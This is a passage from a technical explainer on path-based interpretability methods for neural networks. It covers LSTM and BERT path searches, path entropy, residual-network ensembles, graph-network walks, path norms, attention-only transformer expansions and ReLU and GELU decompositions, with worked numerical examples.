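Even 3% is more than a thousand times the share each path would have if all 41,561 contributed equally. But this share falls quickly as sentences get longer, and Lu and colleagues suspected that no path would dominate in much longer sentences. Within the main path, two of the 650 units in the second layer's cell state stood out. Lakretz and colleagues had already identified the same two units in 2019 by switching units off, so an intervention supports this part of the result.

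Lu and colleagues also intervened themselves. They kept the gates on chosen paths and fixed the others at their average values, with these effects on accuracy:

| What remained active | Prepositional phrase | Prepositional phrase and adverb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full model | 87% | 96% |
| Only the subject's main path | 70% | 69% |
| Everything except the subject's main path | 51% | 55% |
| Everything except the other noun's main path | 93% | 99% |

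They concluded that the main paths account for most of the model's handling of number, but the figures support a weaker claim. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the subject's path alone preserved about half of the accuracy above chance. Removing that path eliminated nearly all of the accuracy above chance, but fixing a gate affects every path through it, so the experiment shows only that a few gates are necessary, not that the path itself is.

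### A greedy search in BERT

BERT, a transformer that fills in masked words, has too many paths to list. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) counted at least 10¹¹ paths per sentence, even with whole vectors as nodes, so they used a greedy search. At the first layer, they chose the token position with the largest total score over all the paths through it. They kept that choice fixed, did the same at the next layer, and continued to the output. In a second round, they chose, at each layer, either one attention head or the skip connection, which carries a token's vector past the attention heads unchanged.

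This procedure can miss the strongest path. In the four-path graph from the earlier recursion example, the paths through a total 8 and those through b total 5, so a greedy search chooses a. It then chooses d and finishes with a path of weight 6. The strongest path has weight 9 and runs through b, but a path of weight −4 lowers b's total.

Lu and colleagues checked their search on 100 words in agreement sentences by comparing each path it found with 1,000 random ones. On average, the path found was stronger than 999.96 of them, or all but 0.004%. This result is still compatible with dozens of stronger paths, because the coarser of their two graphs has at least a million paths per sentence, and 0.004% of a million is 40.

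They could not use dynamic programming because their score, like the one for the LSTM, is an average over several inputs. Suppose two consecutive edges have labels 2 and 0 at one input and 0 and 2 at another. The path weight is zero at both inputs, but each label averages 1, so the product of the averages is 1. Storing a separate value for each input solves this for sums but not for the maximum, because the best way to continue from a node then depends on the edges before it. The greedy search tries each candidate only once per layer, so it takes polynomial time, as Lu and colleagues state, not exponential time, as Du and colleagues describe.

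Skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes in the more detailed paths. In the agreement sentences that Lu and colleagues plotted, information about the subject stayed at the subject's position until the last layer, where a single attention head moved it to the masked verb.

Their ablation test is harder to interpret. They kept only the chosen token positions at each layer and set the rest to zero. Accuracy on the agreement tasks was between 96% and 100%, about the same as for the full model. But on two tasks with reflexive pronouns ("himself" or "themselves", "himself" or "herself"), the ablated model scored 98% and 99%, while the full model scored 83% and 73%. A faithful reduction of the model would have repeated its mistakes. The ablated model probably scored higher because the test kept only the paths from words that favored the correct answer, which removed much of what caused the full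 model's mistakes. When the test also kept only the chosen heads and skip connections, accuracy on the agreement tasks fell to between 56% and 70%.

### The strongest path by dynamic programming

Du and colleagues took derivatives at one input at a time, so the recursion could find the strongest path exactly. They recorded whether this path took the skip connection, the queries, the keys or the values where a token's vector enters a layer.

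Du and colleagues began with a task whose solution they could predict. A one-layer transformer with two heads and 16-dimensional vectors had to decide whether the first number in a sequence of ten appeared again, and it learned to do this perfectly from 10,000 examples. The natural solution is to compare the first token's query with the keys of the others, so the researchers expected strong paths through the first token's query and the repeated token's key. They found both, and the strongest path ran through the repeated token's key.

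The next experiment examined subject-verb agreement in a BERT model with six layers, eight heads per layer and vectors of 512 numbers. It used 670 of 1,000 sentences with attractors, keeping those in which the subject and the attractors were single tokens. The output was the difference in log probability between the correct and incorrect verb forms. For the subject, the strongest path mostly followed the skip connection in the first five layers. In the last layer it always went through attention, with 76% of its gradient passing through the keys. The attractors showed a similar pattern with smaller values. Averaged over all tokens, the strongest path mostly followed the skip connection in every layer.

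Part of this result follows from the architecture. BERT predicts the verb from the final vector at the masked position. In the last layer, the subject's skip connection and query affect only the subject's own position, so the subject can reach the masked verb only through its key or its value. The experiment shows how the subject's influence is divided between the two.

The 76% figure also describes only the strongest path, which may carry a tiny part of the whole derivative. Ordinary derivatives could measure the totals for all paths through the subject's value and all paths through its key. Freezing the last layer's attention pattern leaves the value part, and subtracting this from the full derivative gives the key part.

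A search for the strongest path also tends to favor skip connections. Suppose a layer contributes a derivative of 4 through 64 hidden units, 1/16 from each, while the skip connection contributes a derivative of 1 along a single edge. The layer's total contribution is four times as large, but the strongest path takes the skip connection because 1 is larger than 1/16. The search by Lu and colleagues has less of this bias because it treats each head as a whole, but it still compares each head separately with the skip connection.

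### Path entropy and difficulty

Du and colleagues expected path entropy to rise with task difficulty, because they thought a network would need more of its paths to solve a harder problem. To test this, they trained two-layer transformers on a range of artificial tasks, such as detecting whether a sequence contains certain numbers or classifying it by how many ones it contains. They measured difficulty by minimum description length, which grows when a model needs more data to learn the labels. They estimated it by training on larger and larger portions of the data and adding up the losses. They ran the training three times for each task and discarded runs with validation accuracy below 90%.

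The results contradicted the hypothesis. As difficulty rose, entropy fell among the tasks with two possible answers, but first fell and then rose among the counting tasks. Du and colleagues speculated that a network relies on fewer paths as a task becomes moderately hard and needs more of them beyond some point, but they did not test this.

The other experiment used BERT and 1,000 agreement sentences with one to four attractors, on the assumption that more attractors make a sentence harder. Longer sentences have more paths, so Du and colleagues compared only sentences of similar length. They found almost no correlation between entropy and the number of attractors. They noted that this number may be a poor measure of difficulty, so it is unclear whether the hypothesis is wrong or the measure is.

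Entropy rose with sentence length in BERT and with the width of a small MLP. This is unsurprising, since the maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of paths, which grows with both. The MLP's task was to classify examples by one of four input features, and that feature had higher entropy than the three irrelevant ones. Low entropy therefore doesn't indicate that an input is useful to the network.

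All these experiments were small, taking about ten CPU-hours in total, partly because the software needed minutes for a single sentence.

### Path length in residual networks

Paths can also be grouped by length. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied an image classifier with 54 modules, each of which adds its output to a running vector, as the layers of a transformer do. A path can enter or skip each module, so there are 2⁵⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, paths. More than 95% of them pass through 19 to 35 modules.

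Veit and colleagues sampled 1,000 paths of each length, meaning the number of modules a path goes through. For each path, they sent the gradient backward through the modules on that path and around the others, then measured its size at the input. The size fell roughly exponentially with path length. They estimated each length's total contribution to the gradient by multiplying the average size by the number of paths of that length. Nearly all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

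This estimate ignores cancellation because it adds up the sizes of gradients even when they point in opposite directions. The polynomial method described earlier would remove the cancellation problem and the need for sampling, and would take at most 55 times as much computation as an ordinary backward pass.

The experiments on deleting modules fit the estimate. Removing any one module eliminated half of the routes but barely affected accuracy, except for a few modules that reduce the image's resolution. Removing ten modules left about one route in a thousand and raised the error from about 6% to around 20%. Short routes survive such deletions far more often than long ones. By Veit and colleagues' formula, about 10% of the routes through ten modules remain, but only about 0.04% of those through 27.

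They also trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active for each batch of images, so that typical paths were as long as the influential ones. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, and the difference was not statistically significant. Long paths are therefore unnecessary for training a good classifier, though an ordinary trained network might still use them.

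### Walks through graph networks

A graph neural network takes a graph as its input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In each layer, every node updates its vector using those of its neighbors, so a route through the layers traces a walk on the input graph. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, gave each walk a score using layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique starts with the output and works backward, dividing each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For a unit with inputs aⱼ and weights wⱼ, the basic rule gives input j the share

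aⱼwⱼ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ

These shares replace local derivatives as edge labels. They add up to one at every unit, so the walk scores in a ReLU network without biases add up to the output. Schnake and colleagues usually added a parameter γ to the rule, which gives extra weight to positive connections and makes the scores less noisy.

They tested each method by using its scores to choose which nodes to add to a graph so that the output would rise quickly, or which to remove so that it would change little. Across seven model and task combinations, walk scores were best or tied for best in 13 of 14 comparisons. The exception was adding nodes in a sentiment classifier, where a method that optimizes a selection of edges did slightly better. This is better evidence than most path measures have, because the test changes the input and observes the effect. However, computing walk scores takes a lot of computation,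 because each walk needs a separate backward pass.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, used dynamic programming to find the strongest walks without scoring them all. They distinguished paths through single neurons from walks through whole nodes, each of which holds many neurons. For neuron paths, they took absolute values and found the strongest path exactly. They then grouped the remaining paths by where they first depart from the strongest one, found the strongest path in each group, and repeated this until they had as many paths as they wanted.

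Finding the strongest walk through whole nodes is harder because a walk's score is a sum over all the neuron paths inside it, and a maximum of sums does not split into smaller maxima. The strongest neuron path can also lie outside the strongest walk. If one walk contains a single neuron path of weight 5 and another contains ten paths of weight 1, the strongest neuron path is in the first walk, but the second walk has twice the total score. Xiong and colleagues therefore used an approximation that treats the columns of each label matrix as roughly equal when choosing the next node.

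Xiong and colleagues tested the approximate search on simulated epidemics among 1,000 people, where a four-layer network predicted who would be infected and the true chains of infection were known. The search found its top walk in 0.137 seconds, while scoring every walk would have taken more than 10¹¹ seconds. The true chain was among the top five walks in 94% of cases. On smaller graphs, where they could compare the results with an exhaustive search, the approximation was accurate when γ was at least 0.2 but poor when γ was zero. At γ = 0, relevance propagation is equivalent to multiplying gradients by inputs, so the approximation may also work poorly for ordinary gradient paths.

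### Path norms

A path norm depends only on the trained weights, whereas all the measures so far also depend on an input. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) introduced a path-based penalty of this kind in a study of how the size of the weights limits what a ReLU network can learn. The simplest version, the L¹ path norm, multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path and adds up the products. For a ReLU network without pooling or biases, one forward pass computes it, with every weight replaced by its absolute value and every input set to 1.

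The path norm bounds how much the network can respond to any change of input. A ReLU unit either passes its input on or blocks it, so on a given input each path contributes either its full product of weights or nothing. The L¹ norm assumes that every path is open and that no two paths cancel. For a network with one output, it follows that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ (L¹ path norm) · (largest change in any input number)

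The bound holds for changes of any size, unlike a prediction from the derivative, but it can be extremely loose. In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) extended path norms to networks with skip connections, biases and max-pooling, though not to attention. They computed a norm of 1.3 × 10³⁰ for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The norm would have to be about 10 or less for their theorem to give a useful bound on the classifier's error on new images. Repeatedly removing small weights and retraining reduced it to about 10¹⁷, which is still far too large.

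Their figures also show how widely the products of weights spread. The L² path norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared products, was only 250. Dividing the L¹ norm by the L² norm and squaring the result gives a lower bound on the effective number of paths, as defined earlier through entropy:

(1.3 × 10³⁰ / 250)² ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁵

A list of the few strongest paths could not describe such a network. But this figure comes from the weights alone, and the paths open on one image could be more concentrated.

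### Changing the coordinates

Gonon and colleagues emphasize that path norms do not change when we reorder the units in a layer, or when we multiply the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number. Neither operation changes what the network computes, so a good measure should stay the same under both. Other ways of rewriting the network also preserve its function, but most path measures change under them.

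Suppose a linear network has one input, two hidden units and one output. The weights from the input to the hidden units are (1, 0), and so are the weights from the hidden units to the output, so the two paths have weights 1 and 0. If we rotate the hidden coordinates by 45 degrees and adjust the output weights to match, both sets of weights become (1/√2, 1/√2), and each path has weight 1/2. The network still returns its input unchanged.

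For weight matrices W₁ and W₂, we can replace W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹, where M is any invertible matrix, not just a rotation. The product W₂W₁ stays the same because M⁻¹M cancels. For example, if W₁ is the column (1, 0), W₂ is the row (1, 0), and M has rows (1, 999) and (1, 1000), the weights become (1, 1) and (1000, −999).

| Hidden coordinates | Path weights | Sum | Largest absolute weight | Entropy (nats) |
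| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Stretched and skewed | 1,000 and −999 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.69 |

The sum over paths depends only on the function the network computes, but the strongest path and the entropy also depend on the coordinates in which we write the hidden layer.

Real networks are not linear, and their activation functions single out a set of coordinates for the neurons inside an MLP layer. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Rotating the hidden layer of an MLP therefore changes what the network computes. An LSTM's gates also act on each number separately, so they single out coordinates for its cell states.

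It does not cover the residual stream of a transformer. No activation function acts on the stream directly, because every layer reads from it through one matrix and writes to it through another. If we rotate the stream by a matrix R, replacing each writing matrix W by RW and each reading matrix V by VR⁻¹, every query, key, value and hidden neuron keeps exactly the same value. This also works with normalization in models that normalize only the copy each layer reads. After we move the learned scale and the subtraction of the mean into neighboring matrices, normalization only divides the vector by a multiple of its length, which a rotation preserves. The function the network computes therefore does not require any coordinates of the stream to be special, though training may still make some special in practice.

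BERT is less flexible because it normalizes the stream itself, and the learned scale for each coordinate stays there. A rotated BERT would compute the same function, but it would need a full matrix in place of each set of scales, so it would no longer have the standard architecture. The strongest paths that Du and colleagues found run through single coordinates of this stream. Rotating the stream could change the paths' weights and even the branch they take, but the total derivative through the keys would change only by the rotation.

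The entropy depends on how we divide a network into units, even where the coordinates are fixed. Replacing a ReLU neuron with two identical copies and halving their outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but splits each path through the neuron into two paths of half the weight. If all paths pass through the neuron, the entropy rises by log 2. Lu and colleagues acknowledged a related problem in their LSTM study, where describing the same model by gates or by neurons changes the size of each path's contribution.

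Treating the whole residual vector as one node removes the dependence on its coordinates, because the edge labels are then matrices and the rotations cancel between one matrix and the next. The route scores that Lu and colleagues computed for BERT have this advantage. However, the recursion no longer finds the strongest route exactly, a problem that Xiong and colleagues also met in graph networks.

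## When a network's output is itself a sum over paths

Bauer's formula expresses the gradient of any differentiable network as a sum over paths, however nonlinear the network is. The output itself is a sum over paths only if every operation along the paths is linear, or if researchers freeze enough of the network to make it linear.

### Linear residual networks

A residual network passes a vector through a series of blocks, each of which adds something to it. Suppose every block is linear, so that block ℓ adds Aₗr to the current vector r. The block then multiplies r by I + Aₗ, where I is the identity matrix. For two blocks and an input x,

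output = (I + A₂)(I + A₁)x = x + A₁x + A₂x + A₂A₁x

Each factor has one term for skipping a block and one for going through it, so expanding the product for L blocks gives 2ᴸ terms, one for each path. In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) write out this expansion and suggest measuring each path's importance by the size of its matrix.

With single numbers instead of matrices, let the blocks multiply by 0.5 and −0.2, and let x = 1. Then

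(1 + 0.5)(1 − 0.2) = 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.2

The same four numbers are also the path weights of the gradient, because the derivative of a linear block is the block itself. Splitting the gradient of a linear network is therefore the same as splitting its output.

The terms also give the effect of deleting a block. Deleting block 1 removes the terms 0.5 and −0.1, which lowers the output by 0.4, to 0.8. Deleting only block 2 raises the output by 0.3, to 1.5. These two effects add up to a fall of 0.1, but deleting both blocks lowers the output by 0.2. The sums differ because the path of weight −0.1 goes through both blocks, so adding the separate effects counts it twice.

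### Nonlinear blocks

If block ℓ adds fₗ(r), where fₗ can be any function, the output is

x + f₁(r₀) + f₂(r₁) + … + f_L(r_{L−1})

where r₀ = x and rₗ is the vector after block ℓ. This sum has only L + 1 terms, one for each block plus the input (in a transformer, the embedding). For two blocks it is

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

The last term cannot generally be split into f₂(x) + f₂(f₁(x)), with one part for each route into block 2, because a nonlinear function of a sum is not generally the sum of the function's values. One can still draw every route through the network separately, but the output is not the sum of the routes. An informal online note proposed a similar split for whole transformers, as a sum of nonlinear paths, and its writer marked the mathematics as wrong after a reader raised this objection.

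Suppose block 2 adds −0.2r² instead of −0.2r. The vector after block 1 is 1.5, so block 2 adds −0.45 and the output is 1.05. The mistaken expansion gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 · 1² − 0.2 · 0.5² = 1.25, which is too high by 0.2 because it omits the cross term −0.2 · 2 · 1 · 0.5 = −0.2. This term depends on both routes into the block, so it can't be assigned to either one alone.

The gradient of the same network still has four path terms. The slope of −0.2r² at r = 1.5 is −0.6, so the path weights are 1, 0.5, −0.6 and 0.5 · (−0.6) = −0.3. They sum to 0.6, which is exactly the derivative of the output but far from the output itself.

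Chen and colleagues draw this distinction in a footnote, noting that the exponential expansion still holds for gradients. To get 2ᴸ terms for the output of a nonlinear network, they have to add a remainder, which does not necessarily shrink as they refine the approximation. The 2⁵⁴ paths that Veit and colleagues counted in their image classifier are likewise terms of its gradient, not of its output.

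Even the split into L + 1 terms applies only to the residual stream. A transformer normalizes the stream once more before computing the logits, and *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that this nonlinear step makes it impossible to separate any one head's contribution to the logits exactly.

### Averaging the gradient from a baseline

Gradient paths can be made to add up to an output, but this requires a second input, the baseline, for comparison. The path scores that Lu and colleagues computed for the LSTM do this by averaging derivatives along a straight line between the two inputs. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent definition and extends it to any part of a network by summing the contributions of its paths. The contributions of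 all paths in the network add up to the difference in output between the two inputs because integrating a derivative recovers the total change.

In the example with the squared block, we can use x = 0 as the baseline, where the output is also 0. As x rises from 0 to 1, the slope of block 2 falls linearly from 0 to −0.6, so its average slope is −0.3.

| Path | Weight at x = 1 | Contribution from x = 0 to x = 1 |
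| --- | --- | --- |
| Past both blocks | 1 | 1 |
| Through block 1 only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Through block 2 only | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Through both blocks | −0.3 | −0.15 |
| Total | 0.6 | 1.05 |

The contributions add up to the output, but we can't use them to predict what happens when we cut a path. If x no longer reaches block 2 directly, the block receives only 0.5 and adds −0.05 instead of −0.45, so cutting this path removes −0.4, not −0.3. If we had already cut the other route into block 2, cutting this one would remove −0.2. The contribution of −0.3 is the average of these two effects, known as the Shapley value. Liu and colleagues found that contributions also matched Shapley values in their own nonlinear toy network, and that cutting a path in the intact network again gave a different number.

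Path contributions can reveal cancellation that doesn't show up in a single score for a neuron. In one of their experiments, on a small classifier of handwritten digits, a neuron in the first hidden layer was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. That small total could mean that all 16,384 paths onward from the neuron were weak, or that strong ones cancelled. The path contributions showed that large positive and negative terms cancelled almost perfectly.

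Averaging over inputs rules out the simple recursion for the strongest path, so Lu and colleagues used a greedy search in BERT. Liu and colleagues keep a queue of partial paths, each with an upper bound on the strength of any complete path that starts with it, and always extend the one with the highest bound. Once a complete path reaches the front of the queue, no unexplored path can be stronger, so the search is exact. On a laptop, it handled a network with about 10²⁸ paths. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of paths requested, but this isn't guaranteed for every network.

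### Path expansion in attention-only transformers

Freezing the attention patterns makes a transformer without MLP layers linear, apart from normalization, so no baseline is needed. Elhage and colleagues used this linearity to write the logits as a sum over paths. They credit Dong and colleagues with deriving the same structure earlier, in a study of what attention networks can express.

With its pattern frozen, head h adds Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ Wʰ xⱼ to the stream at position i. The number Aʰᵢⱼ is the attention from position i to position j, and Wʰ = W_O W_V is the product of the head's output and value matrices. In a two-layer model, let g stand for a head in layer 1 and h for a head in layer 2, and let xⱼ be the embedding of token j. After layer 1, the stream at position j is

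yⱼ = xⱼ + Σ_g Σₖ Aᵍⱼₖ Wᵍ xₖ

Layer 2 adds Σ_h Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ Wʰ yⱼ at position i. Substituting the formula for yⱼ and multiplying by the matrix W_U, which converts the stream to logits, gives four groups of terms:

- the direct path, W_U xᵢ
- single heads in layer 1, Σ_g Σⱼ Aᵍᵢⱼ W_U Wᵍ xⱼ
- single heads in layer 2, Σ_h Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U Wʰ xⱼ
- pairs of heads, Σ_g Σ_h Σⱼ Σₖ Aʰᵢⱼ Aᵍⱼₖ W_U Wʰ Wᵍ xₖ

With 12 heads in each layer, there are 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms, or 13².

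The direct path uses only the current token, so it can represent only which tokens tend to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A single head can also use an earlier token. The head's attention pattern depends on the current token and the earlier ones, but the effect of attending to a token on the logits depends only on that token. Elhage and colleagues point out that, as a result, a head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

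Elhage and colleagues call each pair of heads a virtual attention head, because it behaves like a head with the pattern AʰAᵍ and the matrix WʰWᵍ. If head h gives 80% of its attention to the previous token and head g gives 90%, the virtual head gives at least 72% to the token two places back. They often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may make the second kind unnecessary.

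The expansion holds only for the prompt that supplied the attention patterns, and it can hide a necessary component. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in layer 2, which locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They find the right position using a layer-1 head that records the preceding token at each position. That head affects the result through the induction head's keys, which help determine its attention pattern. With the pattern frozen, the expansion attributes the copying to the induction head alone, although the mechanism would fail without the layer-1 head.

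### Measuring paths by the number of heads

A path's order is the number of heads it goes through. Virtual heads could matter together even if each one is negligible, and their number grows quickly with order. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 single heads, 9,504 virtual heads of two heads each and 380,160 of three. Computing every term separately would be slow, so Elhage and colleagues devised a way to measure all the paths of one order together by running the model several times.

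1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Compute and save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Record the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Compute and save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. Record the loss.
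4. Repeat step 3 until the paths of every order are included.

In step 2, every head receives only the embeddings because no other head has added anything. The logits therefore come from the direct path alone, and each saved output comes from a single head acting on the embeddings. Step 3 adds these outputs, so the logits now include all paths of order 0 and 1. The heads in layer 2 now receive the embeddings plus the layer-1 outputs, so their saved outputs include paths through two heads. Each further run raises the highest path order by one.

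The linear network from the beginning shows the bookkeeping, with its two blocks in the role of heads.

| Run | Block 1 saves | Block 2 saves | Added to the stream | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 and −0.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 and −0.3 | 1.2 |

The differences between successive outputs are the totals for each order, which are 1 for the direct path, 0.3 for the paths through one block and −0.1 for the path through both. The polynomial method from the discussion of semirings gives the same totals, since (1 + 0.5z)(1 − 0.2z) = 1 + 0.3z − 0.1z².

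Differences in loss are harder to interpret because the loss is a nonlinear function of the logits, so it doesn't add up across orders as the logits do. The drop in loss between two runs measures how much the paths of one order help once all the shorter paths are present, and those paths might help more or less on their own.

In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads had only a small marginal effect, while single heads, especially those in layer 2, mattered much more. They stressed that this result doesn't measure how layer 1 shapes the queries and keys of layer 2, because every run uses the original attention patterns. They also suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

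A later correction to the same work changed a diagram of how strongly each layer-2 head reads from each layer-1 head. The diagram was based on the size (Frobenius norm) of products of the heads' weight matrices. To save time, the software moved matrices from one end of a product to the other, which preserves the product's trace but can change its norm. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) and B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), then AB is zero but BA is not. The corrected diagram showed more composition between heads than the original. In particular, two of the induction heads also rely on a layer-1 head that attends to the last several tokens. The error affected only this diagram, so the ablation result for virtual heads still stands.

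That result does not necessarily hold even for other tiny models. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) trained a model with two layers of one head each and no MLPs or normalization. The model's task was to name whichever of two people a short sequence mentions only once. Subtracting the layer-1 head's output from the input to the layer-2 head's values reduced accuracy by about 93%. This leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so it removes exactly the virtual-head term. The task does not require virtual heads, because Adhikari found that a single layer with two heads also solves it perfectly.

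### Path expansion with MLP layers

An MLP layer interrupts the expansion because its activation function is nonlinear, so a neuron's output does not split into a sum of contributions from the paths into it. Elhage and colleagues note that the expansion still works on either side of the activation function. In a one-layer transformer with frozen attention, the input to each MLP neuron is a sum over paths from the tokens, and the neuron's output affects the logits linearly.

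Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used path expansion in this partial form. They trained a two-layer transformer, with one attention head and one MLP per layer, on sequences from Markov chains, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. They kept each MLP whole and split the output of the second attention layer into the parts that came from the embedding, the first attention layer and the first MLP. They reused the normalization divisor from the full stream for each part so that the parts would add up.

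This gave them a graph with 23 edges. They replaced the vector on one edge at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. The evidence for their circuits therefore comes from interventions, and the expansion only determined which edges they could test.

If the training data contained enough different chains, the network learned to predict the next state from whatever had followed the current state earlier in the sequence. To explain why it learned this suddenly, Gibson and colleagues built a simpler model in which the whole prediction is a sum over four paths:

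prediction = w_A x_N + w_B Σᵢ A¹_Nᵢ xᵢ + w_C Σᵢ A²_Nᵢ xᵢ + w_D Σᵢ Σⱼ A²_Nᵢ A¹ᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here x_N is the last state in the sequence, A¹ and A² are the patterns of the two heads, and the four weights are nonnegative and add up to one. The terms are the direct path, the two single heads and the virtual head.

Suppose the sequence is a b a b a c a, the first head attends to the previous state, and the second attends to positions that follow an earlier a. The direct path then predicts a, and the first head predicts c. The second head gives b a probability of 2/3 and c a probability of 1/3, the proportions in which they have followed a so far. The virtual head goes back one step from those positions and predicts a. The trained solution puts all the weight on the second head's term and none on the first's, even though the second head depends on the first to identify which positions follow an a.

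To arrive at a sum this simple, Gibson and colleagues had to assume a good deal:

- Each state has its own coordinate, with no learned embedding.
- The two heads write to separate parts of the stream, so their value matrices can be dropped.
- The first MLP is unnecessary.
- A weighted average can replace the second MLP.
- Attention depends on relative position through a simple added bias, in place of the rotary encoding used in the full network.

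They also used the symmetry between states to reduce the remaining matrices to a few numbers. Dropping the first MLP is the boldest of these steps, because their interventions showed that the second head's queries, keys and values ran mainly through it. They argue that an induction head does not need this MLP and that the essential computation is the same without it.

The simplified model reproduced the long plateau and sudden improvement seen in training. It predicted that the time until the improvement grows with sequence length N roughly as N/log N. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this scaling in the simplified model and in a two-layer transformer with learned matrices, but that transformer also lacked the first MLP and used the simpler position bias. They acknowledge that the theory does not capture the effects of more sophisticated optimizers and position encodings.

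## Nonlinear activation functions

To carry a path expansion through an MLP layer, researchers have to divide the activation function's output among the terms summed in its input. They can multiply every term by the same fixed number, approximate the function with polynomials, or apply the function to each term separately and add a correction for the difference.

### ReLU networks as sums over active paths

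ReLU multiplies its input z by a gate g, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Freezing the gates at their values on one input makes the whole network linear. For a ReLU network without biases, *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm* (2018) writes the output as

f(x) = Σ (over all paths p) x_p · Π (weights along p) · Π (gates along p)

where x_p is the input number at which path p starts. A path is active if all its gates are 1, and only active paths contribute. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021) describes the result as a subnetwork that the input selects and that alone produces the output.

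The gate is also the derivative of ReLU (except at z = 0, where ReLU has none). The derivative of f with respect to an input is therefore the sum of the active path weights from that input, as *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) points out. Multiplying each input by its derivative and adding the products gives exactly f(x). This failed for the toy function at the beginning, where the products summed to −1.282 instead of 0.718. The gradient graph of a ReLU network without biases allows both exact computation and exact reconstruction, and all the semiring methods apply to its paths.

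*Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) accounts for biases by adding paths from each bias's neuron to the output, with the bias in place of the input value. For example, ReLU(u + v + b) with u = 3, v = −2 and b = 1 is 2. Multiplying u and v by their derivatives and adding the results gives 3 − 2 = 1, and the bias path adds the remaining 1. Gonon and colleagues also apply the formula to max-pooling, which outputs the largest of its inputs and so acts as a gate that is open for that input and closed for the others.

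The set of active paths can change greatly between inputs. *Rapid training* describes a simplifying assumption by Balduzzi and colleagues that half of the units in each layer are active on a typical input and a quarter are active on both of two different inputs. In a network with ten hidden layers, one path in 1,024 would then be active on a given input, and one in 1,024 of those would also be active on a second input.

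### Removing a term

Even for a single neuron, terms that add up to the output may not correctly predict the effect of removing an input. Let a neuron compute ReLU(u + v) with u = 3 and v = −2. The gate is open, so the terms are 3 and −2, and they add up to the output, 1. Since u's term is 3, setting u to zero should lower the output by 3, but the output falls by only 1, from 1 to ReLU(−2) = 0.

The prediction is correct until the gate closes. As u falls from 3 to 2, the output falls from 1 to 0, exactly as the frozen network predicts. Lowering u further leaves the output at 0. Removing v instead raises the output from 1 to 3, which matches the prediction because the gate stays open.

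An expansion with frozen gates gives a component no credit for switching a neuron off. If v were −4, the output and both terms would be zero, although removing v would raise the output to 3.

The same reasoning applies to a whole network. *GLAI* (2025) notes that each pattern of open and closed gates defines a region of inputs in which the network is linear. Path terms predict the effect of any change that leaves every gate as it was, but deleting a component of a large network will usually flip many gates.

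### Ratios and derivatives

Many language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which is defined as

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Here the derivative and the multiplier that reproduces the output are different numbers:

| Input z | Output | Ratio of output to input, Φ(z) | Derivative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.954 | 0.977 | 1.085 |
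| 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| −1 | −0.159 | 0.159 | −0.083 |
| −2 | −0.046 | 0.023 | −0.085 |

We have to freeze the ratio of the activation's output to its input for the terms to add up to the output. With u = 3 and v = −2, the input is 1, and the ratio gives the terms 2.524 and −1.683, which add up to the output, 0.841. The derivative gives 3.250 and −2.167, which add up to 1.083.

The derivative predicts the effect of small changes better than the ratio does. Raising u by 0.1 raises the output by 0.109, while the derivative predicts a rise of 0.108 and the ratio predicts 0.084. Neither works for large changes. Removing u lowers the output by 0.887, but the derivative predicts a drop of 3.250 and the ratio predicts 2.524.

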